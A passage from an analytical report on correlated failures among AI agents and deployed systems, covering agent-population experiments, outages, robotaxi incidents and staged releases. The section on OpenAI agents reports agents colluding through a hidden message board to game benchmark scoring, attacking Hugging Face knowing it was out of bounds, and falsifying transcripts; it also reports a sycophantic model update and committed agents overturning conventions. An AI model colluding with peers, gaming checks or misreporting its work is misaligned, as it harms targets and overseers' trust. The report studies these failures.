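Sparse links delayed agreement in these cases but did not prevent it, and in one case they made it possible. Llama agents never settled on "young" or "old" in the fully mixed populations, but always did on the two sparsest networks. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the links before every conversation, the agents again failed to agree, so they needed repeated meetings with the same few neighbours to reach consensus.

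The arrangement of links can matter even when their number is fixed. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) used live calls to Gemini 2.0 Flash to run 16 agents, each with three neighbours, and offered them ten letters instead of two words. Networks made of tight clusters kept more competing letters than networks with short paths between all agents. Longer memories made the clustered networks settle sooner and the short-path networks settle later.

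### Overturning a convention

A convention shared by a whole population may still be easy to overturn. Passaro and colleagues took populations of 10,000 agents that had settled on one word and replaced some of the agents with committed ones that always proposed the other. They searched for the critical share, the smallest share of committed agents that overturned the convention in at least half of the runs. A rival word usually needs many supporters at once, whereas a planted false claim can spread from one agent.

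On the network with hubs, the median critical share was 3% when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest links. All three represent almost the same share of places in conversations, because an agent's chance of joining a conversation rises in proportion to its links. The top 3% or so average about 55 links, compared with 8.6 for the whole population, so they fill about 16% of the places. The 35% with the fewest links fill about 17%. On the more even network, the corresponding medians were 6%, 13% and 15%, and all three amount to about 13% of the places.

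An operator assessing this risk should therefore measure how often untrusted agents take part in conversations, because the number of such agents alone is a poor guide to the risk. Results also varied widely around the medians. Some conventions collapsed with no committed agents, and others survived until at least 95% of the population was committed.

For most models, networked populations were easier to overturn than fully mixed ones. With Phi-4, the median critical share for displacing the word the model favoured was 29% in fully mixed populations and 13% in networks with four links per agent. With GPT-4o, it fell from 17% to 12%. With Llama, the share needed to displace its favoured words rose from 24% to 31%. The order that Passaro and colleagues predicted for the four networks held in five of the eight combinations of model and direction.

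This weakness is harmful when it helps an attacker displace a sound convention, but useful when it helps an operator correct a bad one. Having fewer links did not generally make these populations more robust.

### Separate groups that reach the same result

Results from Flint and colleagues suggest that splitting a population into isolated groups often fails to prevent uniform agreement when every group runs the same model. They varied the size of fully mixed populations and recorded which word won. For GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", the chance that "African" won was 60% with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and essentially 100% with 1,000.

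In a small group, the result can depend on chance in the first few conversations. In a larger group that chance averages out, and the result depends on how the model responds to its memories. If an operator runs ten isolated groups of three agents each, all ten settle on the same word less than 1% of the time. With 100 agents in each group, they do so about 83% of the time, and with 1,000 almost always. The groups exchange no messages, so they agree because they share the same policy for responding to memories.

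Populations of different models can settle on different words. Populations of Qwen's QwQ and of Phi-4 settled on "her" over "his", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his", although single agents of all four had nearly the same initial preference. Testing a single agent can therefore give the wrong idea of what a group will choose. Llama agents with empty memories favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Flint and colleagues call this gap between individual and group preferences collective misalignment. The agents still did what the game rewarded, so the gap is a failure only if the operator cares which word the group settles on.

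Isolated groups can also diverge widely. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted a well-known experiment on how people choose music. Agents took turns to pick four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics and decide which to recommend. For each of 13 models, one population of 1,440 agents chose without seeing others' recommendations. Eight populations of 720 saw a running count of recommendations for each song, with the titles in random order. Eight more saw the counts with the most recommended songs listed first.

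When agents could see the recommendation counts, separate populations of the same model favoured different songs because early choices became self-reinforcing. In nearly every model, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents who chose independently did. The result probably differs from that of the naming game because a running count includes every early recommendation, whereas an agent in the naming game remembers only its last five conversations.

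This study also varied how strongly agents influenced one another. Sorting the list by popularity moved recommendations further from independent choices in 12 of the 13 models, by 65% on average among those 12. But showing the counts was enough to cause herding in every model, even when the list was in random order. Hiding the counts would have removed this herding, while weaker influence would only have reduced it.

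Alignment looks more like a failure here, since a recommender that repeats its first few choices is of little use. Human populations in the original experiment moved back towards independent preferences in 15 of 16 cases, while the AI populations did not consistently correct themselves. Hashemi and colleagues caution that the two experiments are not closely matched, because people heard the songs and chose how many to sample. Models that scored higher on general benchmarks herded less, but did not necessarily correct themselves.

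### Competing for a limited resource

When agents compete for a scarce resource, acting alike is itself the failure. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents repeatedly decided whether to request a resource that could serve between one and six of them. The agents ran on very small language models, including GPT-2. They didn't know the resource's capacity and saw only how many agents had requested it in recent rounds.

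When the resource had room for only one agent, the most elaborate agents, which learned from rewards and could form groups, overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds. Seven agents each requesting it independently with a probability of one in seven would have overloaded it in about 26% of rounds. The ranking of agent types reversed once there was room for more than about half the agents, and the most elaborate agents then caused almost no overload.

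Johnson attributes the reversal to group size. The agents usually split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent alone. Three agents that act together overload a resource with room for two but not one with room for four. The independent agents also had an advantage, because Johnson set their request rate from the capacity, which the language models could not see. The results therefore do not show that simple AI models would do better under scarcity.

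In this experiment, an additional link between agents let them sense one another's tendencies and form groups. At a capacity of two, overload was 11.9 percentage points lower than with similar agents that lacked this link. The groups limited how many agents moved together. When the resource was plentiful, however, they made overload slightly more common. Johnson programmed the rules for forming groups, so the experiment does not show that agents would form them unprompted.

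Larger models have the same difficulty. In Mori and Johnson (2026), *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, four agents shared a resource with room for two. Large models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%, compared with the 31% expected if each agent had flipped a coin. The comparison between model sizes is weak because the runs also differed in other ways, such as the agents' assigned personalities.

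Overload is not always evidence of synchrony. If three agents independently request a single place 80% of the time each, they will overload it in about 90% of rounds. When Mori and Johnson told three agents to be optimistic, overload reached 89%, mainly because each agent asked too often, as their choices were only weakly correlated from round to round.

*Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) measured the correlation between newer models' choices in the minority game, in which 11 agents each pick one of two sides. Those on the less crowded side win a point, and the rest lose one. Each agent saw the last three winning sides and its own record. The choices of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents had a correlation of about 0.24, while those of the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were almost uncorrelated. A single Pro agent playing with ten Flash-Lite agents scored 0.11 points more per round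 than they did. When there were six Pro agents, they scored 0.33 points less per round than the other five agents, because six agents that pick the same side are always the majority.

Chong and colleagues also gave every agent a private random number that it could use to vary its choices. With six Pro agents, the correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.09, but they still did 0.24 points worse than the others. These differences are uncertain because each condition had at most three runs.

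The agents in these three studies influenced one another mainly through the record of past rounds, and none of the studies tested what happens without it. Experiments with no such record suggest that removing it would not be enough to prevent synchrony. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), pairs of different models picked the same answer 36% of the time when their answers did not affect any reward, compared with 14% for people. Pairs that agreed more often in that test also tended to agree more often when rewarded for differing. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports that similar reasoning helps two copies of a model when they need to choose the same action and hurts them when they need to choose different ones. Because these models were not linked, an operator who wanted them to act differently would have to make them reason differently or assign them different roles in advance.

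## Failures observed across deployed AI systems

Faults are harder to trace in deployed systems than in experiments, where a researcher can change one link and leave everything else alone. Deployed systems usually share several things at once, and the companies that run them publish only part of what went wrong. Still, enough is known about some large incidents to judge whether a fault spread from one system to another or reached them all from one source.

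The six incidents in the table illustrate different kinds of sharing. They do not show how common each kind of failure is.

| Incident | How many systems failed | How the fault reached them | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Claude and Grok outages, September 2026 | Three companies' services | Unconfirmed; possibly a shared data centre for two of them | Each company repaired its own service within hours |
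| Faulty GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Potentially every conversation with that version | From the provider | OpenAI restored an earlier version |
| Waymo cars in freeway construction zones, 2026 | Up to seven cars in a day | Every car already had the flaw | A software update, then a second pause |
| Waymo cars in a San Francisco blackout, December 2025 | At most 829 cars | From the power cut, then through a shared queue and blocked roads | Waymo parked its cars and resumed the next day |
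| Baidu cars in Wuhan, March 2026 | About 100 cars | Reportedly from a lost cloud connection | Partial service after four months |
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, July 2026 | About 700 agents | Through messages between agents | Many of the agents' runs ended |

### Overlapping outages at three companies

On the morning of 3 September 2026, three of the best-known AI services in the United States failed at overlapping times. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* gives the start times for Claude and Grok, and eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* gives the length of Grok's outage. The other times and the companies' explanations come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). In Coordinated Universal Time, the sequence was:

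- Claude returned errors from about 13:23 until 16:16. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue.
- Grok was down from 13:30 for three hours and 37 minutes. Its developer, SpaceXAI, reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee.
- ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex were unavailable to some users from 14:43 until about 15:17. OpenAI blamed a routing error, and later recorded a second period of errors.

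Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI also apologised to unnamed "compute partners". Anthropic may have been one of them, because ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* mentions an agreement for Anthropic to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. Claude and Grok also began to fail within seven minutes of each other. A common cause in Memphis is therefore the most plausible explanation for those two outages, though neither company has confirmed it. Claude recovered 51 minutes before Grok, perhaps because Anthropic could move work to the other suppliers' data centres it uses.

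ChatGPT's trouble started more than an hour later. According to ITPro, some people on the social network X suggested that users of Claude and Grok had switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. That would be contagion, with users carrying the load from one service to the next. The timing only partly supports this idea, because OpenAI fixed the routing error while both rivals were still down and displaced users should still have been arriving. Those users could have caused the second period of errors, or the ChatGPT outage could have been a coincidence.

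There is no public count of the deployments that failed. Claude's and Grok's programming interfaces were both affected, so any business with a product built on either one could have had problems. If the Memphis explanation is right, a business that used Grok as its backup for Claude had less protection than it might have expected from using two different companies.

### Changes sent to every user

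In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI went back to an earlier version within days.

This was a common cause, which reached every user from the provider. Its effects probably varied a good deal with the request. Someone who asked for a train time might have noticed no difference, while someone who wanted an honest opinion of a business plan could have been misled. Such a fault can also be harder to detect than an outage, because the system keeps working without an error message.

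A central change can also break only some of the systems it reaches. OpenAI reports that in another ChatGPT incident, incorrect settings in its protection against traffic attacks stopped parts of the web page from loading. For about three hours, on and off, up to 20% of page loads showed no response. Many users solved the problem by refreshing the page, but others saw nothing until OpenAI corrected the settings. If every attempt had failed independently 20% of the time, two refreshes would have left fewer than one user in 100 without a response. Repeated attempts by some users therefore probably failed for the same reason.

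### Cars with the same driving software

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs thousands of cars on the same driving software. In 2026, some of them drove into freeway construction zones, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. One car drove past closure signs in Phoenix on 11 April, and five did so on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working.

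Waymo estimated that all 3,871 cars capable of driverless freeway travel had the defect. Seven of them, about one in 550, failed on 18 May. That day, the others did not encounter the conditions that exposed it. A count of failures would therefore have badly understated how many cars were unsafe near a freeway closure.

The recall report gives dates for 13 failures, 12 of which happened on two days. Independent failures would rarely cluster like that, but identical cars could easily fail together when they meet the same closures. The report also mentions undated events, which may have been more spread out.

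Waymo restricted freeway driving after the May failures and began sending out corrected software on 16 June. Every driverless car had it by 29 June. Because the cars share software, the company could repair the whole fleet in two weeks, but any weakness remaining in the new version also reached every car.

On 5 November three Waymo cars again entered a construction zone, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The next day another tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo said its recent encounters with construction zones in California had caused no injuries or collisions. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and the company paused freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The public record does not show whether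 the June repair was incomplete or the November cars had a new fault.

The pause took far more cars out of freeway service than the fault did. When every car runs the same software, a mistake by three of them is a reason to doubt them all, so a precaution can take a whole fleet out of use even if failures are rare.

### Robotaxis that stopped in the road

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025 and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge of requests created a backlog. Some cars waited at junctions for an answer and added to the congestion.

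In a later filing to California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help, though in more than 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic.

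The power cut was a common cause, but the queue for remote help was a form of coupling. Each request lengthened the wait for every other car, even though the cars sent one another no messages. A queue can also fail suddenly. In the simplest mathematical model,

average delay = 1/(answering rate − request rate).

If remote workers can answer 600 requests an hour and 500 arrive, the average delay is 36 seconds. When 590 arrive, the average delay is six minutes, ten times as long for 18% more requests. Above 600, the backlog keeps growing. These rates are invented, but the same pattern may explain why, by Waymo's account, the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours and the requests became a problem only at about 5 p.m.

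City records suggest that the trouble began earlier. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic. Later, a stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold.

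Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of internet law, points out that some stopped robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis, so freeing one might require moving another first. This part of the failure did spread from car to car, because the cars shared a road and without any messages between them.

Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and told its cars to park or return to their depots. The city received the most reports of trouble after that, between 6 and 8 p.m. Service resumed the next day except where the power was still off.

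On the evening of 31 March 2026, many of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), puts the number at 80 to 100 and reports that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a safety rule that made each one stop where it was. Some passengers were stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page for Baidu lists 100 or more cars and notes that police reported no injuries.

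On that account, the failure had a common cause and contagion played almost no role, though stopped cars may have blocked others here too. The safety rule is sensible for one car that loses its connection, but it creates a new danger when about a hundred cars follow it at once on main roads. 凤凰网 reports several rear-end collisions. The explanation is still provisional, as FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) noted in September that Baidu had not disclosed the specific cause.

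Baidu suspended the whole Wuhan service the next day, and cars returned only in August, in some outlying districts. San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, reports that China had also suspended its authorisation for robotaxis for several months. Restoring the trust of regulators and the public can take far longer than repairing a technical fault, which may take hours.

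### Agents that drew one another into an attack

The clearest case of contagion began in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark of hacking skill, intending each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages through a shared internal service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

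*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their work. Most agents that began looking for a way to cheat had tasks that could not be completed as instructed. The benchmark's creators estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of its targets. The agents worked together to look for ways to fool the automatic scoring, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scoring worked.

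The agents were already similar before they exchanged any messages. About 95% of those involved were copies of one research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and many had impossible tasks. These similarities probably made them receptive to the plan, but the plan itself spread between agents. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack, more than 90% soon joined in. Their recorded reasoning shows that they knew the activity was out of bounds, and that they joined because they thought it would help the group and because they tended to help their peers.

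The agents that never used the board are not a fair comparison group, because most of those that found it were already searching for a way to cheat and so may have been more willing to join an attack. The growth in numbers is also a poor measure of how contagious the behaviour was. OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, and a reproduction factor calculated from the growth would treat them as agents that others had persuaded to join.

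Communication also let the agents do things that, in Wijk and colleagues' judgement, even long-running agents of similar ability would probably not have managed alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. In the contagion models described earlier, spreading an error to more agents only increases the number of wrong agents. Here the agents became more capable as the group grew, an effect with no obvious equivalent in dispersal between patches.

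Participation in the attack fell sharply on 12 July. By then, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators identified, and the attack had produced little that helped with the scoring. An agent's direct influence ends with its run, but the messages it left can still reach new agents. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that agents had left one another notes during training as early as May. OpenAI now plans to train models to distrust instructions from other agents that arrive outside approved channels (Kovacs, *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

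Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and caught errors in the agents' analysis. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, all in what looked like obvious tests. The conclusion that the attack spread through messages is more reliable than the details of what individual agents did, because it does not depend on any single transcript.

### What incident reports leave out

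Public databases and newspapers record failures. To find out whether coupled systems fail together more often than uncoupled ones, a researcher also needs to know how many systems were coupled and how often they ran without failing.

A count of joint failures can't show whether sharing a provider makes them more likely unless we also know what fraction of all deployment pairs share one. Suppose a database lists 20 joint failures, 18 of them between deployments with the same provider. If 90% of all pairs share a provider, we would expect 18 even if sharing made no difference. If only half do, joint failures are nine times as frequent among pairs that share a provider as among pairs that don't.

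The same information is missing for the September outages. Walker (2026) observed that morning, in *Widespread AI outage underway*, that outages are common but it is unusual for all three services to fail at once. How often this would happen by chance depends on how common outages are. If each service has r outages a year at random times, and each outage lasts a fraction d of a year, all three overlap about 3r³d² times a year. If each company has one three-hour outage a week, all three overlap by chance about once in 20 years. If each has a three-hour outage every other day, they overlap about twice a year.

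The estimate also assumes that outages are equally likely at any hour. If weekly outages all fall within the same quarter of the week's hours, perhaps because engineers make changes and customers are busiest during the working day, a triple overlap occurs about once every 15 months. The shared timetable would then be a kind of common cause, even if the companies shared no equipment.

The Claude and Grok outages started seven minutes apart, which is better evidence of a link than their overlap. If each service had one outage a week at a random time, two particular services would start failing within seven minutes of each other about once in 14 years. If the outages were concentrated in a quarter of the hours, this would happen four times as often. The evidence for a link is still circumstantial, but the apology to SpaceXAI's partners makes it considerably stronger.

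Even the number of systems that failed can be uncertain:

- OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, lists Gemini among the services whose outages the companies confirmed. Walker and eWeek both reported that Google had not confirmed one.
- SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, describes more than 1,500 stalled Waymo cars in the blackout. It appears to have counted stops as cars, because only 829 were in the area.
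- People first thought that one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face, as Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes.

The first two errors made a joint failure look larger than the evidence supports, and the third made one look hundreds of times smaller.

Companies also hold most of the evidence. San Francisco could not see how long each Waymo car had stopped, or where, because Waymo had claimed confidentiality for its detailed reports. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation of its agents covered, though it agreed on the questions with the investigators. It could also remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators state that they noted in the text any removal important to their conclusions.

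SFMTA identified 42 incidents with robotaxis between 2 p.m. and midnight on the day of the blackout, and six on the previous Saturday. This is one of the few comparisons here with an ordinary day, and it suggests a sevenfold increase. The true increase could be larger, because city staff were too busy to record everything they saw. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the cars' shared design from that of the blackout itself without a group of robotaxis on the same streets that did not depend on the same queue.

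## What happens when coupling is limited

OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update and Waymo parked its cars, but only after the faults had reached many systems. Operators can limit such failures in advance by releasing updates in stages, keeping several versions in use, dividing infrastructure into units that can fail separately, or giving deployments separate memory and data. Each method blocks only some of the routes by which a fault can spread.

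| Method | What it can stop | What it leaves open | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | A bad update reaching every deployment at once | Faults that appear only after the waiting period; flaws that every copy already has | Companies' accounts of outages |
| Different versions | A mistake that is new in one version | Flaws that all the versions inherited | A few incidents |
| Separate infrastructure | A crash or overload spreading beyond one unit | A bad change sent to every unit; services that the units still share | One company's engineering account |
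| Separate memory or data | False entries spreading through a shared store | Messages; outside sources that every deployment reads | Indirect, from experiments with shared memory |

Most of this evidence comes from ordinary software, whose operators have long run large fleets. No controlled study appears to have measured whether any of these methods reduces joint failures among AI deployments.

### Fast routes around a staged release

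In a staged release, a provider sends an update to a small share of deployments first and to the rest after a waiting period. If problems appear in the first group, the provider can withdraw the update before most deployments receive it.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike caused a mass IT outage by sending a faulty file to its customers' Windows computers. CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* explains that the company already released new versions of its main program, the Falcon sensor, in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But these controls did not apply to the faulty file, which was "rapid response content", a type of update to the sensor's threat detection.

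CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of Windows sensors were online again by 29 July, ten days after the outage. The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the recovery was nearly complete. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) lists extra deployment layers and acceptance checks among the changes the company had made. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* quotes the new procedure, in which content that passes an initial "canary" test moves to successively wider groups of computers, and the company withdraws it if problems appear. These documents do not show how many later faults the new stages caught.

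Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had two similar outages in late 2025. Cloudflare (2025) traced the first, on 18 November, to a bug in the program that generated a file for detecting bots. It lasted about two hours and ten minutes, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan the company published in December. The second, on 5 December, lasted about 25 minutes and affected 28% of the applications behind the network. Both outages began with a change to configuration, the settings that adjust how software behaves. Cloudflare already released software in stages, but it sent configuration changes to data centres in hundreds of cities within seconds.

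The December outage started with an urgent security repair. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, reports that Cloudflare was gradually increasing the amount of memory in which its firewall held each request, to protect customers from a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. During this release, engineers noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. They switched the tool off with a change that went to the whole network at once, and that change caused the outage. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare’s latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)* points out that the change had looked harmless. If it had been released in stages, even a short first stage would very probably have revealed the fault, because the fault appeared so quickly.

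All three outages came through a fast route at a company that also had a staged one. How strongly this supports staging depends on the share of changes that took the fast route. If staging made no difference and 95% of changes took the fast route, the chance that all three faults came through it would be 86%. If half of changes did, the chance would be 12.5%. The companies' accounts do not include these shares. They also describe only faults that got through, so they are a poor guide to how many faults the staged routes stopped.

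### Cloudflare's changes and the missing comparison

Cloudflare (2026) reported in May that it had completed its plan. In most cases it now releases configuration changes gradually, monitors their effects and reverses them automatically if something goes wrong. The company expects that its systems would now detect the same faulty file before it affected more than a small percentage of traffic.

That prediction is plausible, but the report includes no count of outages before and after the changes. Even a period with no outages after the changes would have to be long to be convincing. If such outages had been happening twice a year on average, seven months without one would occur by chance about 31% of the time, and 18 months without one about 5% of the time.

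Cloudflare made several other changes during the same period, so a fall in outages would not show how much of the improvement came from staging. Its systems now fall back on the last working configuration if they can't read a new one. New coding rules forbid the programming errors behind both outages, and the company argues that the rules would have blocked the faulty code before release. Counting the faulty changes that each stage caught and missed would give better evidence of staging's effect.

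Staging makes each update take longer to reach everyone, but it need not reduce the number of updates. On one of its staged systems, Cloudflare started more than 50 releases in seven days, often starting one before the previous one had reached everyone.

### What the first group can reveal

A fault that immediately stops a service is easy to catch in the first stage of a rollout, but many AI faults are rarer or less visible. On the worst day for Waymo's construction-zone flaw, seven of the 3,871 cars that had it failed. A random 1% of those cars, or 39, would have had only a 7% chance of including any of the seven, so a first stage of that size would probably have missed the flaw that day.

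Monitoring only for crashes and error messages would not have caught the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Cloudflare requires each team to define in advance which measurements indicate that a release has failed. For an AI model, choosing those measurements may be the hardest part, because the provider has to know roughly what kind of fault to look for.

The first group to receive an update also needs to resemble the rest. Cloudflare begins with free customers, whose failures presumably harm it least, but a fault in a feature that only paying customers use might not appear among them. If the first deployments can write to a memory that the others read, they may spread a fault during the waiting period. Even careful staging does not remove a flaw already in every copy's weights, or prevent an outage at a shared data centre from stopping every deployment that depends on it.

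### When waiting leaves systems exposed

Staging is riskiest when an update fixes a flaw that attackers can already exploit. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by some 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws together called PHP2Shell. Either flaw could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer saw the first signs of one flaw in 2024. The security team devised several fixes, but each risked breaking existing programs, creating new weaknesses or forcing changes on other developers. The team was short of staff, knew of no practical attack and "feared the repercussions of shipping the wrong choice". Work stopped and restarted over several months.

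Then the danger became clearer:

- On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day.
- On 17 October one of Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempted attack.
- On 20 October, at about 15:00 UTC, the flaws' identification numbers began to circulate online.
- On 21 October Amazon recorded more attempts between 02:00 and 08:00 UTC. The PHP team had scheduled the fixes for 14:00.

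The Amazon reports come from Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, which collects dated statements about the flaws. The fixes arrived 71 days after Calif's report. Some of that delay was unavoidable because the maintainers had to write and test the fixes.

PHP's maintainers also staged the release of their fixes, though in a different order from Cloudflare. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) describes a plan to get the fixes to the largest web hosts before the public. The maintainers started where a fix would protect the most servers, whereas Cloudflare starts with its least critical customers because a release might break something.

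This order depended on secrecy. Redmond (2026) reported in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* that the PHP team had reserved the right to release the fixes early if details leaked. Publishing a fix can help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the vulnerability. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that mass activity began shortly after the release. A provider that sends a security fix to 1% of deployments and waits may therefore make the other 99% easier to attack.

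Many operators were not ready to act quickly. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes them spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell that it had arrived. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. Like Waymo's pause on freeway rides, this precaution made many systems unavailable at the same time.

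The known damage was small compared with the number of exposed servers. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no mass attacks by late October. Researchers later reported a campaign that had taken control of 25 servers. Whittaker attributes the limited damage to the early distribution of the fixes and the difficulty of exploiting the flaws. Delay left systems open to real attacks, but this case is weak evidence that it caused widespread harm.

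Repairs can also be faulty. In November, PHP's maintainers had to correct an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). A one-day trial would probably have missed this problem, because a website with an incomplete fix still works normally.

Holding back a security fix resembles cutting dispersal between habitat patches, but the harm can be harder to undo. Migrants can recolonise an empty meadow years later, whereas a fix that arrives after a break-in may close the original hole but leave in place a backdoor the attacker has installed.

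### Weighing a day's delay

A calculation with invented numbers shows when staging an urgent fix is worthwhile. Suppose a provider sends the fix to 1% of deployments and waits 24 hours before sending it to the rest. If the fix is faulty, it breaks every deployment that receives it, but the provider has a 0.9 chance of catching the fault during the wait. On average, a faulty fix then reaches

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%

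of the fleet. Without staging, it would reach 100%, so staging saves 89.1% of the fleet whenever the fix is faulty.

Meanwhile, attackers breach 0.5% of the remaining unpatched deployments each hour. Over 24 hours they breach 1 − 0.995²⁴, or about 11.3%, of those that are waiting, which is 11.2% of the whole fleet. If a breach is as bad as a breakdown and q is the chance that the fix is faulty, staging pays only when

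0.891q > 0.112,

or when q is above about 13%. Most providers would hope that their fixes fail much less often than that.

The general rule is short:

lowest q at which staging pays = chance of a breach during the wait ÷ chance of catching the fault.

The size of the first group doesn't affect the threshold, because a larger group exposes more deployments to a possible fault but protects more of them from attack in the same proportion. For a routine update, where attackers might breach only 0.001% of deployments an hour, the threshold falls to about 0.03%, so staging would be worthwhile even if only one update in 3,000 were faulty.

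A shorter wait may be better than either a full day or none. The table adds a two-hour wait that catches a fault with probability 0.6, again assuming that 0.5% of unpatched deployments are breached each hour. It shows the average share of the fleet lost to faults and breaches together.

| Chance that the fix is faulty | Release at once | Wait 2 hours | Wait 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 11.3% |
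| 5% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 11.8% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 9.1% | 13.4% |

With a 5% chance of a fault, a day's wait more than doubles the loss, while a two-hour wait cuts it by about 40%. Most of the benefit of staging comes early if faults appear quickly, as they did at Cloudflare. If faults take days to appear, a two-hour wait helps much less than the table shows.

The example leaves out several complications:

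- The breach rate stays constant, whereas it might jump once the fix is public.
- A breach and a breakdown cost the same, and the totals count a deployment twice if it suffers both.
- A provider that catches a fault needs time to write another fix, and the fleet stays exposed until then.
- Every deployment installs the fix as soon as it is available.

The last assumption is often unrealistic. The blog post *php2shell* (Deniz, 2026), which also promotes a software product, reports securing more than 300 websites in 24 hours and presents that as fast.

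The invented breach rate was also far too high for PHP. At 0.5% an hour, a million unpatched servers would have suffered about 113,000 breaches in a day, and there is no sign in the reports of a number close to that. In hindsight, many operators could have waited a day with little harm, but they could not have known this on 21 October. Deniz cites a researcher who needed only about 19 hours to break into an unpatched server baited with $2,000 in Bitcoin.

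The average loss also doesn't show the risk of total failure. If the fix has a 5% chance of being faulty, releasing it everywhere at once gives a 5% chance that the whole fleet breaks together. A 24-hour first stage reduces that chance to 0.5% but raises the average loss to 11.8%. If attackers breach deployments one by one, an operator who mainly fears losing everything might still prefer to wait. But suppose instead that a single automated attack has an 11.3% chance of striking during the wait, and that it would breach every unpatched deployment because they all share the same flaw. The average loss is the same, but waiting now makes a near-total failure more likely than releasing at once does.

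### Keeping different versions in use

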